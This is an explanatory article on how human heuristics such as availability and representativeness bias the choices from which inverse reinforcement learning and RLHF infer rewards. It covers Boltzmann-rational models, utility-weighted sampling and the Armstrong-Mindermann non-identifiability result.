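# Human heuristics and biases as a problem for models that learn from human choices

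## Choices, heuristics and models that learn from them

A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. People use heuristics constantly, usually with good results, but sometimes a heuristic leads them to choose against their own aims. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, showed this with jelly beans. They offered people a dollar each time they drew a red bean and let them choose which bowl to draw from. The small bowl held, for example, 1 red bean in 10, and the large bowl 7 in 100. Someone who wants to win money should choose the small bowl, which pays an average of ten cents a draw, compared with seven for the large one. People frequently chose the large bowl. They said they knew the odds were against them but still felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

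*Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* gives one explanation, that people compared the number of winning beans in each bowl and ignored the totals. Counting winners works when the bowls are the same size. It also does no harm when the odds are equal, so *An indirect debiasing method* treats the choice as an error only when people pass over a better chance, such as 10% for 9%. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* reports that a majority in the original work made this error, preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10.

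Participants may have chosen the full bowl because drawing from it was more fun, and the fun was worth three cents to them. Their own reports are evidence against this, since they spoke of a better chance. Without those reports, the explanation would be hard to rule out from their choices alone. Many machine-learning systems receive only people's choices and have to estimate from them what people want.

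### Learning a reward from choices

Reward is the number a learning system uses to represent how much a person values an outcome; economists call it utility. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward from their actions, for instance working out from a driver's routes how the driver trades time against tolls. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, trains a model on a reward estimated from people's comparisons of its outputs. Traditionally, developers first fit a reward function to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to make the model produce outputs that score highly (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025).

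Both methods need a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs turn into choices. Someone who draws from the large bowl may like large bowls, or may want dollars and have made a mistake. A learning system's conclusion depends on the human model its designers gave it.

The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, with random error and no systematic error. For two options A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

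$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A-r_B))}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0, every choice is a coin flip. If A's reward is higher by 1, a person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. The log odds of choosing A, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B, equal $\beta(r_A-r_B)$. For a single pair of options, a model can therefore estimate the difference in reward by converting the share of people who choose A to log odds and dividing by β.

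RLHF arrives at the same formula through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which gives A a probability of $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$ of beating B. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r_A}$ gives the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Fixing β at 1 does no harm in itself, because only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula. Doubling β and halving every reward would leave every predicted choice the same.

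Using a fixed β in the formula amounts to treating every departure from the reward as uniform random noise, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational chooser would have to estimate the value of each option perfectly and err only at random when choosing between them. People who judge odds by a shortcut do not choose this way, and a human model that cannot represent how people really choose is misspecified.

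### Why more choices do not correct the error

A systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction each time, so more observations do not cancel it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, compared such errors in judging probability with errors in judging distance by eye. People judge distance partly by sharpness, so an object looks closer the more sharply they see it. This rule is partly valid, because in any one scene the farther objects look less sharp. But on a hazy day everything looks less sharp, so people overestimate distances, and looking again through the same haze does not correct the error.

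Suppose that β = 1 and A is truly better than B by 1, so that people who don't use a shortcut choose A 73% of the time. If a shortcut lowers the log odds of choosing A by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5, people choose A only 38% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational model has no term for the shortcut, so a learner that uses this model converts 38% back into log odds, infers a reward difference of −0.5, and ranks B above A. The standard error of that estimate after $n$ choices is $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share choosing A. For 10,000 choices, the standard error is 0.021 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.46. The interval is narrow, but the estimate has the wrong sign, and a million choices would make the interval ten times narrower around the same wrong value.

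Shifts of the same size do much less damage when their direction is random. The table compares the two kinds of error, with a true difference of 1 in every row.

| What acts on the choices | Share choosing A | Inferred difference | 95% interval after 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random error in the Boltzmann-rational model | 73% | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| A further shift of +1.5 or −1.5, equally likely | 65% | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
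| A shift of −1.5 on a fifth of the choices | 66% | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| A shift of −1.5 on every choice | 38% | −0.50 | −0.54 to −0.46 |

Two-way shifts make the learner underestimate the difference by more than a third, but they cannot reverse the ranking as long as shifts up and down are equally likely. A one-way shift can reverse it if the shortcut governs enough of the choices, about 65% in this example. When the shortcut governs only a fifth of them, people choose A almost exactly as often as they do under two-way shifts, so the share of choices going to A is not enough on its own to detect the bias.

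Choosing a different β would not correct the estimate either. The inferred difference is −0.5 divided by the positive β the designer assumes, so β changes its size but not its sign. Horter and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they trained language models on simulated comparisons in which the biased answer was chosen over the correct one three times out of four. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, the trained models gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two datasets, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training.

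Although one comparison in four had favoured the correct answer, the trained models gave it less than one time in fifty. The likely reason is the second step of RLHF, which pushes a model towards whatever scores higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect for an ideal case. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, an error of $\Delta r$ in the reward difference multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by $\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)$. With the calculated error of −1.5 and λ = 0.5, the odds of A fall by a factor of about 20.

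A shift of 1.5 is large. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who worry that distressing work may change what raters prefer, use a smaller example in which the share choosing one answer moves from 50% to 53%. That changes the fitted reward difference by about 0.12, which matters when two answers are close in quality or when the same small shift recurs across many prompts. Their numbers are illustrative, and they do not claim to have measured an effect.

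They also give a correction for the 10,000-choice calculation if the choices are not independent. When people work in groups of $m$ under shared conditions and their answers correlate by ρ within a group, the effective number of independent observations shrinks by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 10,000 choices are as informative as about 480 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly −0.68 to −0.32 but is still far from the true value of 1, because correlation makes an estimate less precise without shifting its centre.

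### Errors of belief and errors of comparison

So far the shortcut has been just a number in the log odds. In an actual choice between uncertain options, it can affect two steps. The person must judge how likely the outcomes are, and a mistake there is an error of belief. The person must also compare the options using those judgements, and can make an error of comparison even if the probabilities are right.

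Suppose A gives a reward of 4 with probability one half and B gives 1 for certain. A is worth 2 on average, so the true difference is again 1. Ada thinks the chance of winning is only one in eight, so she values A at 0.5 and acts on a difference of −0.5. Ben knows the chance is one half but habitually favours sure things, which shifts his log odds of choosing A by −1.5. Cleo makes no mistake. She has less use for the reward of 4 and values it at 1, so A really is worth 0.5 to her. With β = 1, each of them chooses A 38% of the time, so we cannot tell them apart by counting these choices, however many we observe. Formal proofs show that the same is true of choices in general unless we make further assumptions about the chooser.

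The three differ in how they respond to a change. If Ada learns the true probability, she goes back to choosing A 73% of the time. The same information doesn't change the choices of Ben, who already knew it, or Cleo, who isn't making a mistake. Ada's mistake will also appear in any choice that depends on the event she has misjudged, whereas Ben's will appear wherever a sure thing is offered beside a gamble, whatever the gamble is about. A system that has learned "dislikes A" from all three will predict Ada and Ben badly in new situations, though perhaps not Cleo.

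The jelly bean choice looks like an error of comparison, since people chose the worse bowl while knowing the odds. But it may also involve an error of belief, because people who "felt" they had a better chance may have held both a calculated belief and an intuitive one, and acted on the intuitive one.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment that shows a cleaner error of belief. People read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition, but the two groups gave essentially the same judgements. When there was no sketch, people used the proportions correctly.

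The heuristic behind this is representativeness, which means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles the class. Anchoring, which *Judgment under Uncertainty* also covers, means estimating a quantity by starting from an available value and adjusting it. The availability heuristic means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. It is the most instructive of the three for anyone building a model that learns from choices. It affects people's beliefs, which a record of choices does not contain, and it depends on their memories, which the designer cannot see either. Because many people follow the same news, the same instances can come easily to mind for all of them, so their errors go in the same direction and averaging over people does not remove them. Psychologists have also tested the heuristic experimentally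 in enough detail to know something about when ease of recall misleads people.

Real behaviour seldom shows which heuristic produced it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans seem to have driven instead of flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, reports that traffic on rural interstate highways in the last three months of 2001 was 5.2% above the year before, compared with a rise of about 1% earlier in 2001. He estimates that the switch to driving caused 1,595 additional road deaths over twelve months. According to figures he cites, a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. Availability is one possible explanation, since images of the attacks came to mind easily and may have led people to overrate the danger of flying.

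Gigerenzer considers poor information about risks, drivers' sense of control, and an evolved readiness to avoid events that kill many people at once, and finds that none is a sufficient explanation alone. He also warns that a non-experimental study cannot exclude every alternative explanation for the extra road deaths. *9/11, Act II* attributes regional differences in the extra driving more to people's opportunities to drive than to how close they lived to New York, where stress reactions had been strongest. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* offers an account in which a stronger reaction to disasters that kill many at once need not be a bias. A learner should discount the choice to drive if drivers misjudged the odds of dying in a plane, but if they knew the odds and cared more about avoiding that kind of death, the reward it infers should reflect that preference.

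## How the availability heuristic works and when it misleads

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall instances of it, which is easier than counting every case. Someone estimating a town's divorce rate, for example, may go by how easily divorced acquaintances come to mind. If an event has no obvious precedent, people can imagine ways it might happen. A politician's defeat will then seem likely if it is easy to think of plausible ways the politician could lose support.

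A very short search can be enough for people to judge how easily examples come to mind. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 42 people saw grids of nine letters and had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each in two minutes. On other grids, they wrote the words down. Across 16 grids, the average estimate correlated 0.96 with the average number of words people produced. When the task was to recall members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, the correlation was 0.93. People may extrapolate from the first few seconds, since recall slows in a regular pattern. They may also sense how easy the search would be without retrieving anything, much as they can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

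### When recall tracks frequency

Repetition strengthens memory, so people usually find it easier to recall things they have met often. The availability heuristic uses this relation in reverse and infers frequency from the strength of the memory. Suppose that a class has $N$ instances and a person recalls each of them with probability $a$. Someone who compares two classes by the number of instances recalled will, on average, arrive at the ratio

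$$\frac{N_1 a_1}{N_2 a_2} = \frac{N_1}{N_2}\times\frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

If the recall rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal, the ratio is correct. If they differ, the person still ranks the classes correctly unless the recall rate for the smaller class is so much higher that the person recalls more of its members than of the larger class.

The availability heuristic misled people in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, who played them recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as William Fulbright. In others, the sexes were swapped. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones (65%) and 8.4 of the 20 others (42%). Because the two groups of names were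 almost equal in size, even a small advantage in memory could reverse the answer. With 10 famous names and 29 less famous ones, people with the same recall rates would have remembered about 6 famous names and 12 others, and those using the heuristic would have answered correctly.

Vividness, like fame, can make instances easier to recall without making them more numerous. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Attempted suicides are dramatic, so the clinician remembers those patients best and notices that nearly all of them were severely depressed. But the clinician needs to know what share of depressed patients attempt suicide. That share is small, and the clinician has forgotten the depressed patients who never attempted it. Recent events are also easier to recall, so people who have just passed an overturned car tend to think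 an accident more likely for a while. Tversky and Kahneman also quote Kates, who found in a study of flood plains that managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

People can recall events that they know about only from the news. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) summarises a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues of how people judge the frequency of lethal events. People's estimates correlated strongly with the number of instances they could recall. They overestimated an event's frequency more if it killed many people at once, was usually fatal to those involved, or attracted a lot of media coverage. These findings are correlations, and the three features tend to occur together, so they do not isolate the effect of the news. Other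 explanations of how people judge risks can also account for the correlations.

The wording of a question also affects how easily people think of examples. UNSW's teaching page *The Availability Heuristic* describes asking people how many words in a sample from a novel end in "-ing", or how many end in "g". Every word that ends in "-ing" also ends in "g", but people tend to give a larger number for "-ing" because the longer ending is a better cue for finding words.

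Tversky and Kahneman showed that rewording a problem can switch people from one heuristic to another. They drew a diagram of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and defined a path as a line that takes one symbol from every row. Paths with five Xs and one O make up 40% of the total, and paths with six Xs make up 33%. Yet 54 of 73 people thought the all-X paths were more numerous, presumably because an X was the easy choice at every step of building a path. In a separate test with a one-dollar bonus for the right answer, 38 of 50 students still got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman also presented the problem as a card game in which six players each receive a card from a deck that is five-sixths X. In this version, 71 of 82 people correctly judged that five Xs and one O would be the more common result. The card version gives the proportion in the deck, and people seem to have picked the outcome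 that most resembled it, which is the representativeness heuristic. Two groups can therefore give opposite answers to mathematically identical questions without differing in what they know or want.

### Ease of recall or number recalled

People recalled more of the famous names, and recalled them more easily. Either could explain their judgements, and *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) pointed out that most experiments on availability had the same ambiguity. If people go by how many instances they recall, they are judging from a skewed sample. If they go by how easy the recall felt, someone who struggles to produce a long list may conclude that what they are listing is rare.

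To separate the two, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 female students at a German university to describe 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In pretests, most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but found it very hard to go beyond ten. The students then rated themselves on questions about assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. Among students who described assertive acts, the average on a ten-point scale was 6.3 after 6 examples and 5.2 after 12, although students who went by the number of examples should have felt more assertive after listing 12. Among those who described unassertive acts, the average was 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. Students who listed 12 unassertive acts therefore rated themselves as more assertive than students who listed 12 assertive ones.

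Each group had only 9 or 10 students, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students produced the same pattern, and this time it was significant, with shifts of about half a point on a nine-point scale. Some of these students heard that other people had found the task easy, and some that others had found it hard. The researchers expected this to change how much the students relied on their own sense of difficulty, but it had no significant effect overall.

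In a third experiment, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, people could blame their difficulty in recalling examples on distracting music. They rated themselves as more assertive after 12 examples than after 6, so they seem to have relied on the number of examples they recalled. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar test on judgements of frequency, which are closer to the original theory than ratings of one's own character. The 28 students gave their lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant had helped them remember, and their highest when they believed something irrelevant had hindered them.

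Many researchers repeated the comparison of short and long lists. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones, might account for up to a third of this effect. People's own reports of ease explained about a third to a half of the effect in the standard experiments. The rest may arise because people who strain to find twelve examples also think of counterexamples or lose confidence in the examples they find.

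The ease-of-retrieval effect itself is now in doubt. In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer tried to apply it to witnesses' confidence in their identifications. They also used a sample of 661 people to try to replicate the original finding by Schwarz and colleagues. The task felt harder or easier as intended in three of their four studies, but they found no evidence that this changed people's confidence or their ratings of their own assertiveness. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critique on the replication blog Replication Index, contends that no empirical support for the effect remains. It argues that Weingarten and Hutchinson did not correct fully for publication bias, and that this bias could explain all 200 significant results it examined.

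That verdict depends partly on a contested choice of statistical correction, but the replication alone is a serious problem because it had more than sixteen times as many participants as the first experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. The failure concerns the feeling of ease and doesn't undermine the famous-names result, which a skewed sample of recalled names is enough to explain. Someone modelling a human judge has better grounds for assuming that judgements follow what the person recalls than that a feeling of difficulty can reverse them.

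### The letter study and its critics

In the best-known evidence for availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, ignoring words of fewer than three letters. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there in a typical text. But 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a related version. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people search memory by first letters, so "kitchen" comes to mind more easily than "ask".

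In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) found this puzzling, because other research had shown that people are good at tracking how often things occur. They noticed that nobody had measured how easily the words come to mind. So they gave 131 German students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in first or second position. For each of 13 letters, the median share of words with the letter in first position was at least 50%, and the average was about 60%. A second measure, the time that 20 students needed to think of a single word, also favoured the first position for every letter. If people judge by availability, they should hardly ever say that a letter is more common in second position.

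Yet people did say so. In three studies with 581 participants in all, judgements rose and fell with the real frequencies. The 390 students in the second study each judged a single letter, and those who judged C, L, N or R, which are all more common in second place in German, did not on the whole favour the first. The best account was that people keep track of individual letters but pull their estimates towards the middle:

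$$\text{estimate} = \text{actual} - 0.7\,(\text{actual} - 50\%)$$

R comes first in about 20% of the German words that have it in first or second position, and the formula predicts that people will estimate 41%. G comes first in 99% of such words, and the predicted estimate is 65%. In the second study, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.65 with people's estimates, compared with 0.35 for the number of words recalled and 0.45 for the speed of recall. Asking people to list words before they judged should have encouraged them to rely on recall, but it raised their estimates for the first position only slightly and did not change the order of the letters.

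Sedlmeier and colleagues worked in German and compared the first position with the second, so they did not repeat the original experiment. The closest English replication they cite, by White, compared first and third positions for ten consonants. People were right about all but K and L, both from the original set. Pulling estimates towards 50% cannot by itself explain Tversky and Kahneman's result, because it would never make a letter that is more common in third position seem more common in first. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the original participants may have failed to ignore very short words. They also object to the choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first than in third position, and all five in the original study came from the other eight. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first position would have been wrong about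 all five.

This objection to the sample is part of Gigerenzer's broader argument that heuristics adapt to the environment in which a person has used them. A fair test should therefore draw its questions from that environment, rather than select only the cases in which a heuristic fails. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite supporting results from other tasks. People's overconfidence about general knowledge shrinks when the questions are a representative sample. The share of people who judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of them alone falls from 80–90% to 0–20% when the question is about frequencies. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) also objected to calling any judgement about a single event an error, because on one view of probability only repeated events have probabilities.

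Tversky and Kahneman partly anticipated that last objection in 1973. They accepted that nobody can know the true probability of a unique event, but thought that we could still tell whether a judgement was likely to be too high or too low if we knew which heuristic the person had used. The famous-names experiment also counts against the claim that questions about frequency remove the bias, because its participants were asked about frequency and four in five got it wrong. The two sides are closer on the usefulness of heuristics than the dispute suggests. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective", though prone to predictable biases.

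They disagree mainly about how well the experiments represent ordinary life, which can vary from one decision to another. Gigerenzer's argument gives good reason to trust someone's sense of how often a familiar bus is late, because their memories come from riding it. It gives much less reason to trust the same person's sense of how often planes crash, because the news reports crashes and hardly ever safe landings. A designer whose model learns from people's choices therefore needs to ask where those people got their memories.

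### Why extreme outcomes might come to mind first

Unlike the ecological argument, which appeals to the environment, Lieder and colleagues' defense of the availability heuristic appeals to the limits of the mind. They start with a person who evaluates an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes and averaging their rewards. If outcomes come to mind as often as they occur, the average is unbiased but can be useless when a rare outcome matters a great deal.

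Lieder and colleagues' first example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where the thrill of surviving has a value of 1 and death has a value of minus one billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of declining the game. They would need to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. People imagine far fewer before deciding, so the researchers asked which outcomes a person should imagine when there is time for only a few.

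Their answer is utility-weighted sampling, named after the economists' word for reward. An outcome $o$ should come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by the distance of its reward from the average:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|r(o)-\bar r|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the real probability of the outcome, $r(o)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the action. Because this rule brings extreme outcomes to mind too often, the person has to discount them afterwards by giving each imagined outcome a weight of $1/|r(o)-\bar r|$. The estimate is the weighted average of the rewards. Statisticians use the same method, importance sampling, to estimate averages that depend heavily on rare cases. The estimates are somewhat biased, but they vary much less from one set of samples to the next.

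Suppose a trip has a 0.999 probability of ending safely, with reward 0, and a 0.001 probability of ending in a crash, with reward −1,000. Its average reward is −1. A person who estimates that average from ten plain samples will draw no crash 99% of the time, since $0.999^{10} = 0.990$, and will then see no risk in the trip. In the remaining 1% of cases, the samples nearly always include exactly one crash, and the person values the trip at −100.

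Under the weighted rule, the safe outcome is a distance of 1 from the average and the crash is a distance of 999. The safe trip therefore gets $0.999 \times 1 = 0.999$ and the crash gets $0.001 \times 999 = 0.999$, so each comes to mind in half of all samples. A typical set of ten has five of each. To correct for the oversampling, the person gives each safe trip a weight of 1 and each crash a weight of 1/999:

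$$\frac{5\times 0 + 5\times\frac{1}{999}\times(-1000)}{5 + 5\times\frac{1}{999}} = -1$$

This is the true value. Sets with three to seven crashes, which make up 89% of all sets, give estimates between −0.43 and −2.33. But a person who assumes that crashes happen as often as they come to mind will conclude that half of all trips end in a crash, and will value the trip at −500.

The effect on decisions depends on the loss from staying at home. The trip carries an average loss of 1, so the person should stay at home if the loss from doing so is 0.2 and go if it is 5. The table shows how often someone who imagines ten outcomes would stay at home in each case.

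| How the person judges | Stays at home when that costs 0.2 (the better choice) | Stays at home when that costs 5 (the worse choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | 1% | 1% |
| Weighted samples, corrected | 99% | 1% |
| Weighted samples, read as frequencies | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A person who relies on plain samples travels, and one who relies on uncorrected weighted samples stays at home, almost regardless of the price of avoiding the trip. The choice depends on the price only when the weighted samples are corrected.

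The correction is less reliable with very few samples. About one in a thousand sets of ten samples contains only crashes, so the person has no safe trips to weigh against them and values the trip at −1,000. Averaged over all possible sets of ten, the corrected estimate of the probability of a crash is 0.0023, more than twice the real figure. With only two samples, the average estimate is 0.25. In this model, even someone who discounts extreme outcomes correctly will overestimate their frequency on average.

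The rule also seems to require knowing the answer in advance, because $\bar r$ is the quantity the person wants to estimate. Lieder and colleagues propose that people use the average reward from similar past decisions instead. The result can be sensitive to this average. If past experience suggested −10 instead of −1, the crash would come to mind in about 9% of samples instead of half. At 0, the safe trip would never come to mind. People need not calculate any of this, because the weighting could happen in memory. If a memory's strength depends on how far the outcome was from the average, a gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won $1,000 once may find that the win comes to mind about as readily as all the losses together.

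For a choice between two options, Lieder and colleagues derive a simpler version in which the person imagines a few scenarios and counts how often each option is better. Suppose the choice is between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average. Winning leaves the person $98 better off than the sure dollar and losing leaves them $2 worse off, so winning comes to mind in proportion to $0.1 \times 98 = 9.8$ and losing in proportion to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Winning therefore makes up 84% of the imagined scenarios. Someone who imagines two scenarios, and flips a coin if they disagree, will choose the gamble 84% of the time. With two samples drawn at the actual probabilities, the person would choose it only 19% of the time, because the other 81% of pairs contain no win. The count needs no correction, because the size of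 the difference has already affected how often each scenario comes to mind. A person might therefore choose well by this method and still greatly overestimate how often such gambles win.

Lieder and colleagues tested the prediction that the more extreme people find an event, the more they overestimate its frequency. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, offered a bonus for accuracy, and analysed the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. Across 37 events, the rank correlation between judged extremity and overestimation was 0.46. People overestimated the number of murders by a factor of about 160 and suicides by a factor of about 10, while their estimates for headaches were 4% too low. The pattern had exceptions, such as major injuries and serious illnesses, which people rated among the five most extreme events but underestimated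 by 22%.

Murders are also much rarer than headaches, and people tend to overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones whatever the subject, as they did with German letters. This may explain part of the correlation. Lieder and colleagues cite an experiment by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often, a difference that rarity cannot explain. The result supports the idea that people remember extremes more easily, but it doesn't show how fully they correct for this when they choose.

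The difference could be very large for a system that learns from choices. Suppose the system is given the real crash rate and assumes that travellers know it too. It would infer from travellers who correct for oversampling that a crash has a reward of roughly −1,000, but it would infer −500,000 from those who take the crash rate directly from what they recall and will give up as much as 500 to avoid the trip.

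## Why the same choices fit many beliefs and preferences

The system's designer could drop the assumption that travellers know the crash rate, but would have to replace it with another. People's choices depend on both what they believe and what they want, so anyone who sees only the choices has to assume something about one to infer the other.

Suppose a householder will pay up to 600 a year to insure against a flood that would cost her 20,000. The true probability of a flood is 1% a year, so the average loss is 200 a year. If she knows this, she must weight the loss at three times its money value, because $0.01 \times 3 \times 20{,}000 = 600$. That weight is reasonable, since losing 20,000 at once might force her to sell the house. But if the memory of a recent flood on her street makes her judge the probability to be 3%, she weights the loss at exactly its money value, because $0.03 \times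 1 \times 20{,}000 = 600$.

Any probability $p$ and weight $w$ with $pw = 0.03$ would explain her choices, including 2% with a weight of 1.5 and 6% with a weight of 0.5. Offering her insurance at hundreds of different prices would determine the figure of 600 precisely, but it wouldn't show which probability and weight produced the 0.03. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Her flood insurance choices alone make the product identifiable, but not the probability or the weight.

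The difference matters when an assistant uses what it has learned to make other decisions for her. The table adds the risk of a fire, which would also cost 20,000 and has a yearly probability of 0.5%. She has no recent fire to remember and judges that probability correctly.

| The most she would pay for | If she knows the odds of a flood and weights the loss at 3 | If she overrates floods and weights the loss at 1 |
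|---|---|---|
| Flood insurance now | 600 | 600 |
| Fire insurance | 300 | 100 |
| Flood insurance once the memory has faded | 600 | 200 |

An assistant that assumed she knows the odds would spend up to 300 on fire insurance that might be worth only 100 to her. An assistant that instead assumed she overrates floods would turn down flood insurance at 300, although it is worth 600 to her if she really does weight the loss at three.

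Now suppose she did overestimate the risk of floods. As the memory fades, her estimate returns to 1% and she will no longer pay more than 200 for flood insurance. An assistant that still assumes her beliefs are accurate can explain this only by a change in her preferences, so it concludes that she minds losing 20,000 a third as much as she used to. It also lowers its limit for fire insurance from 300 to 100. That happens to be correct, but the assistant will raise the limit to 300 again after the next flood.

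A modeller could instead assume that her preferences are stable. The fall from 600 to 200 would then mean that her judged probability of a flood fell by two-thirds. To tell whether it fell from 3% to 1% or from 6% to 2%, the modeller would need a further assumption, such as that she judges the probability accurately once the memory has faded. But her preferences may also have changed. Cleaning up after a flood may have taught her how bad it is, and she may gradually forget that too.

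### Any reward fits any behaviour

The householder's purchases leave two numbers undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a far more general result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs and shortcuts. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that a person with that planner and reward function would follow exactly that policy.

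A real learner has to estimate the policy from a limited record. Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner the complete policy and a full description of the environment, so it can predict every action and more observation would not help. Even so, every possible reward function is compatible with this information. The proof is that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, we can define a planner $p$ that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so $p(R) = \pi$.

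They single out three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. All three reproduce the householder's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the householder |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces her policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and buys insurance at 600 or less out of habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake, and wants each of her decisions for its own sake |
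| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the option she likes least |

Nobody would accept any of these as a description of a person, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which one it used. With a reward of 0 for everything, all actions would score the same, so it could do anything. The greedy pair would make it copy her decisions, including her mistakes, and the anti-greedy pair would make it avoid whatever she does.

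An assistant that assumes nothing about the planner also cannot limit the harm it might do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the shortfall from the best result the assistant could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out. In a single decision between two options whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin keeps its expected regret to at most 1, and no other method guarantees less.

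### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure, whatever the policy, so Occam's razor does not rule them out.

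Start with the simplest planner and reward that produce the householder's behaviour, whatever they are. A program that contains them can compute her policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes hardly any extra code. From the policy, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If all these steps add at most $c$ bits to the program, then

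$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c$$

where $K$ is the complexity. Each degenerate pair is therefore among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

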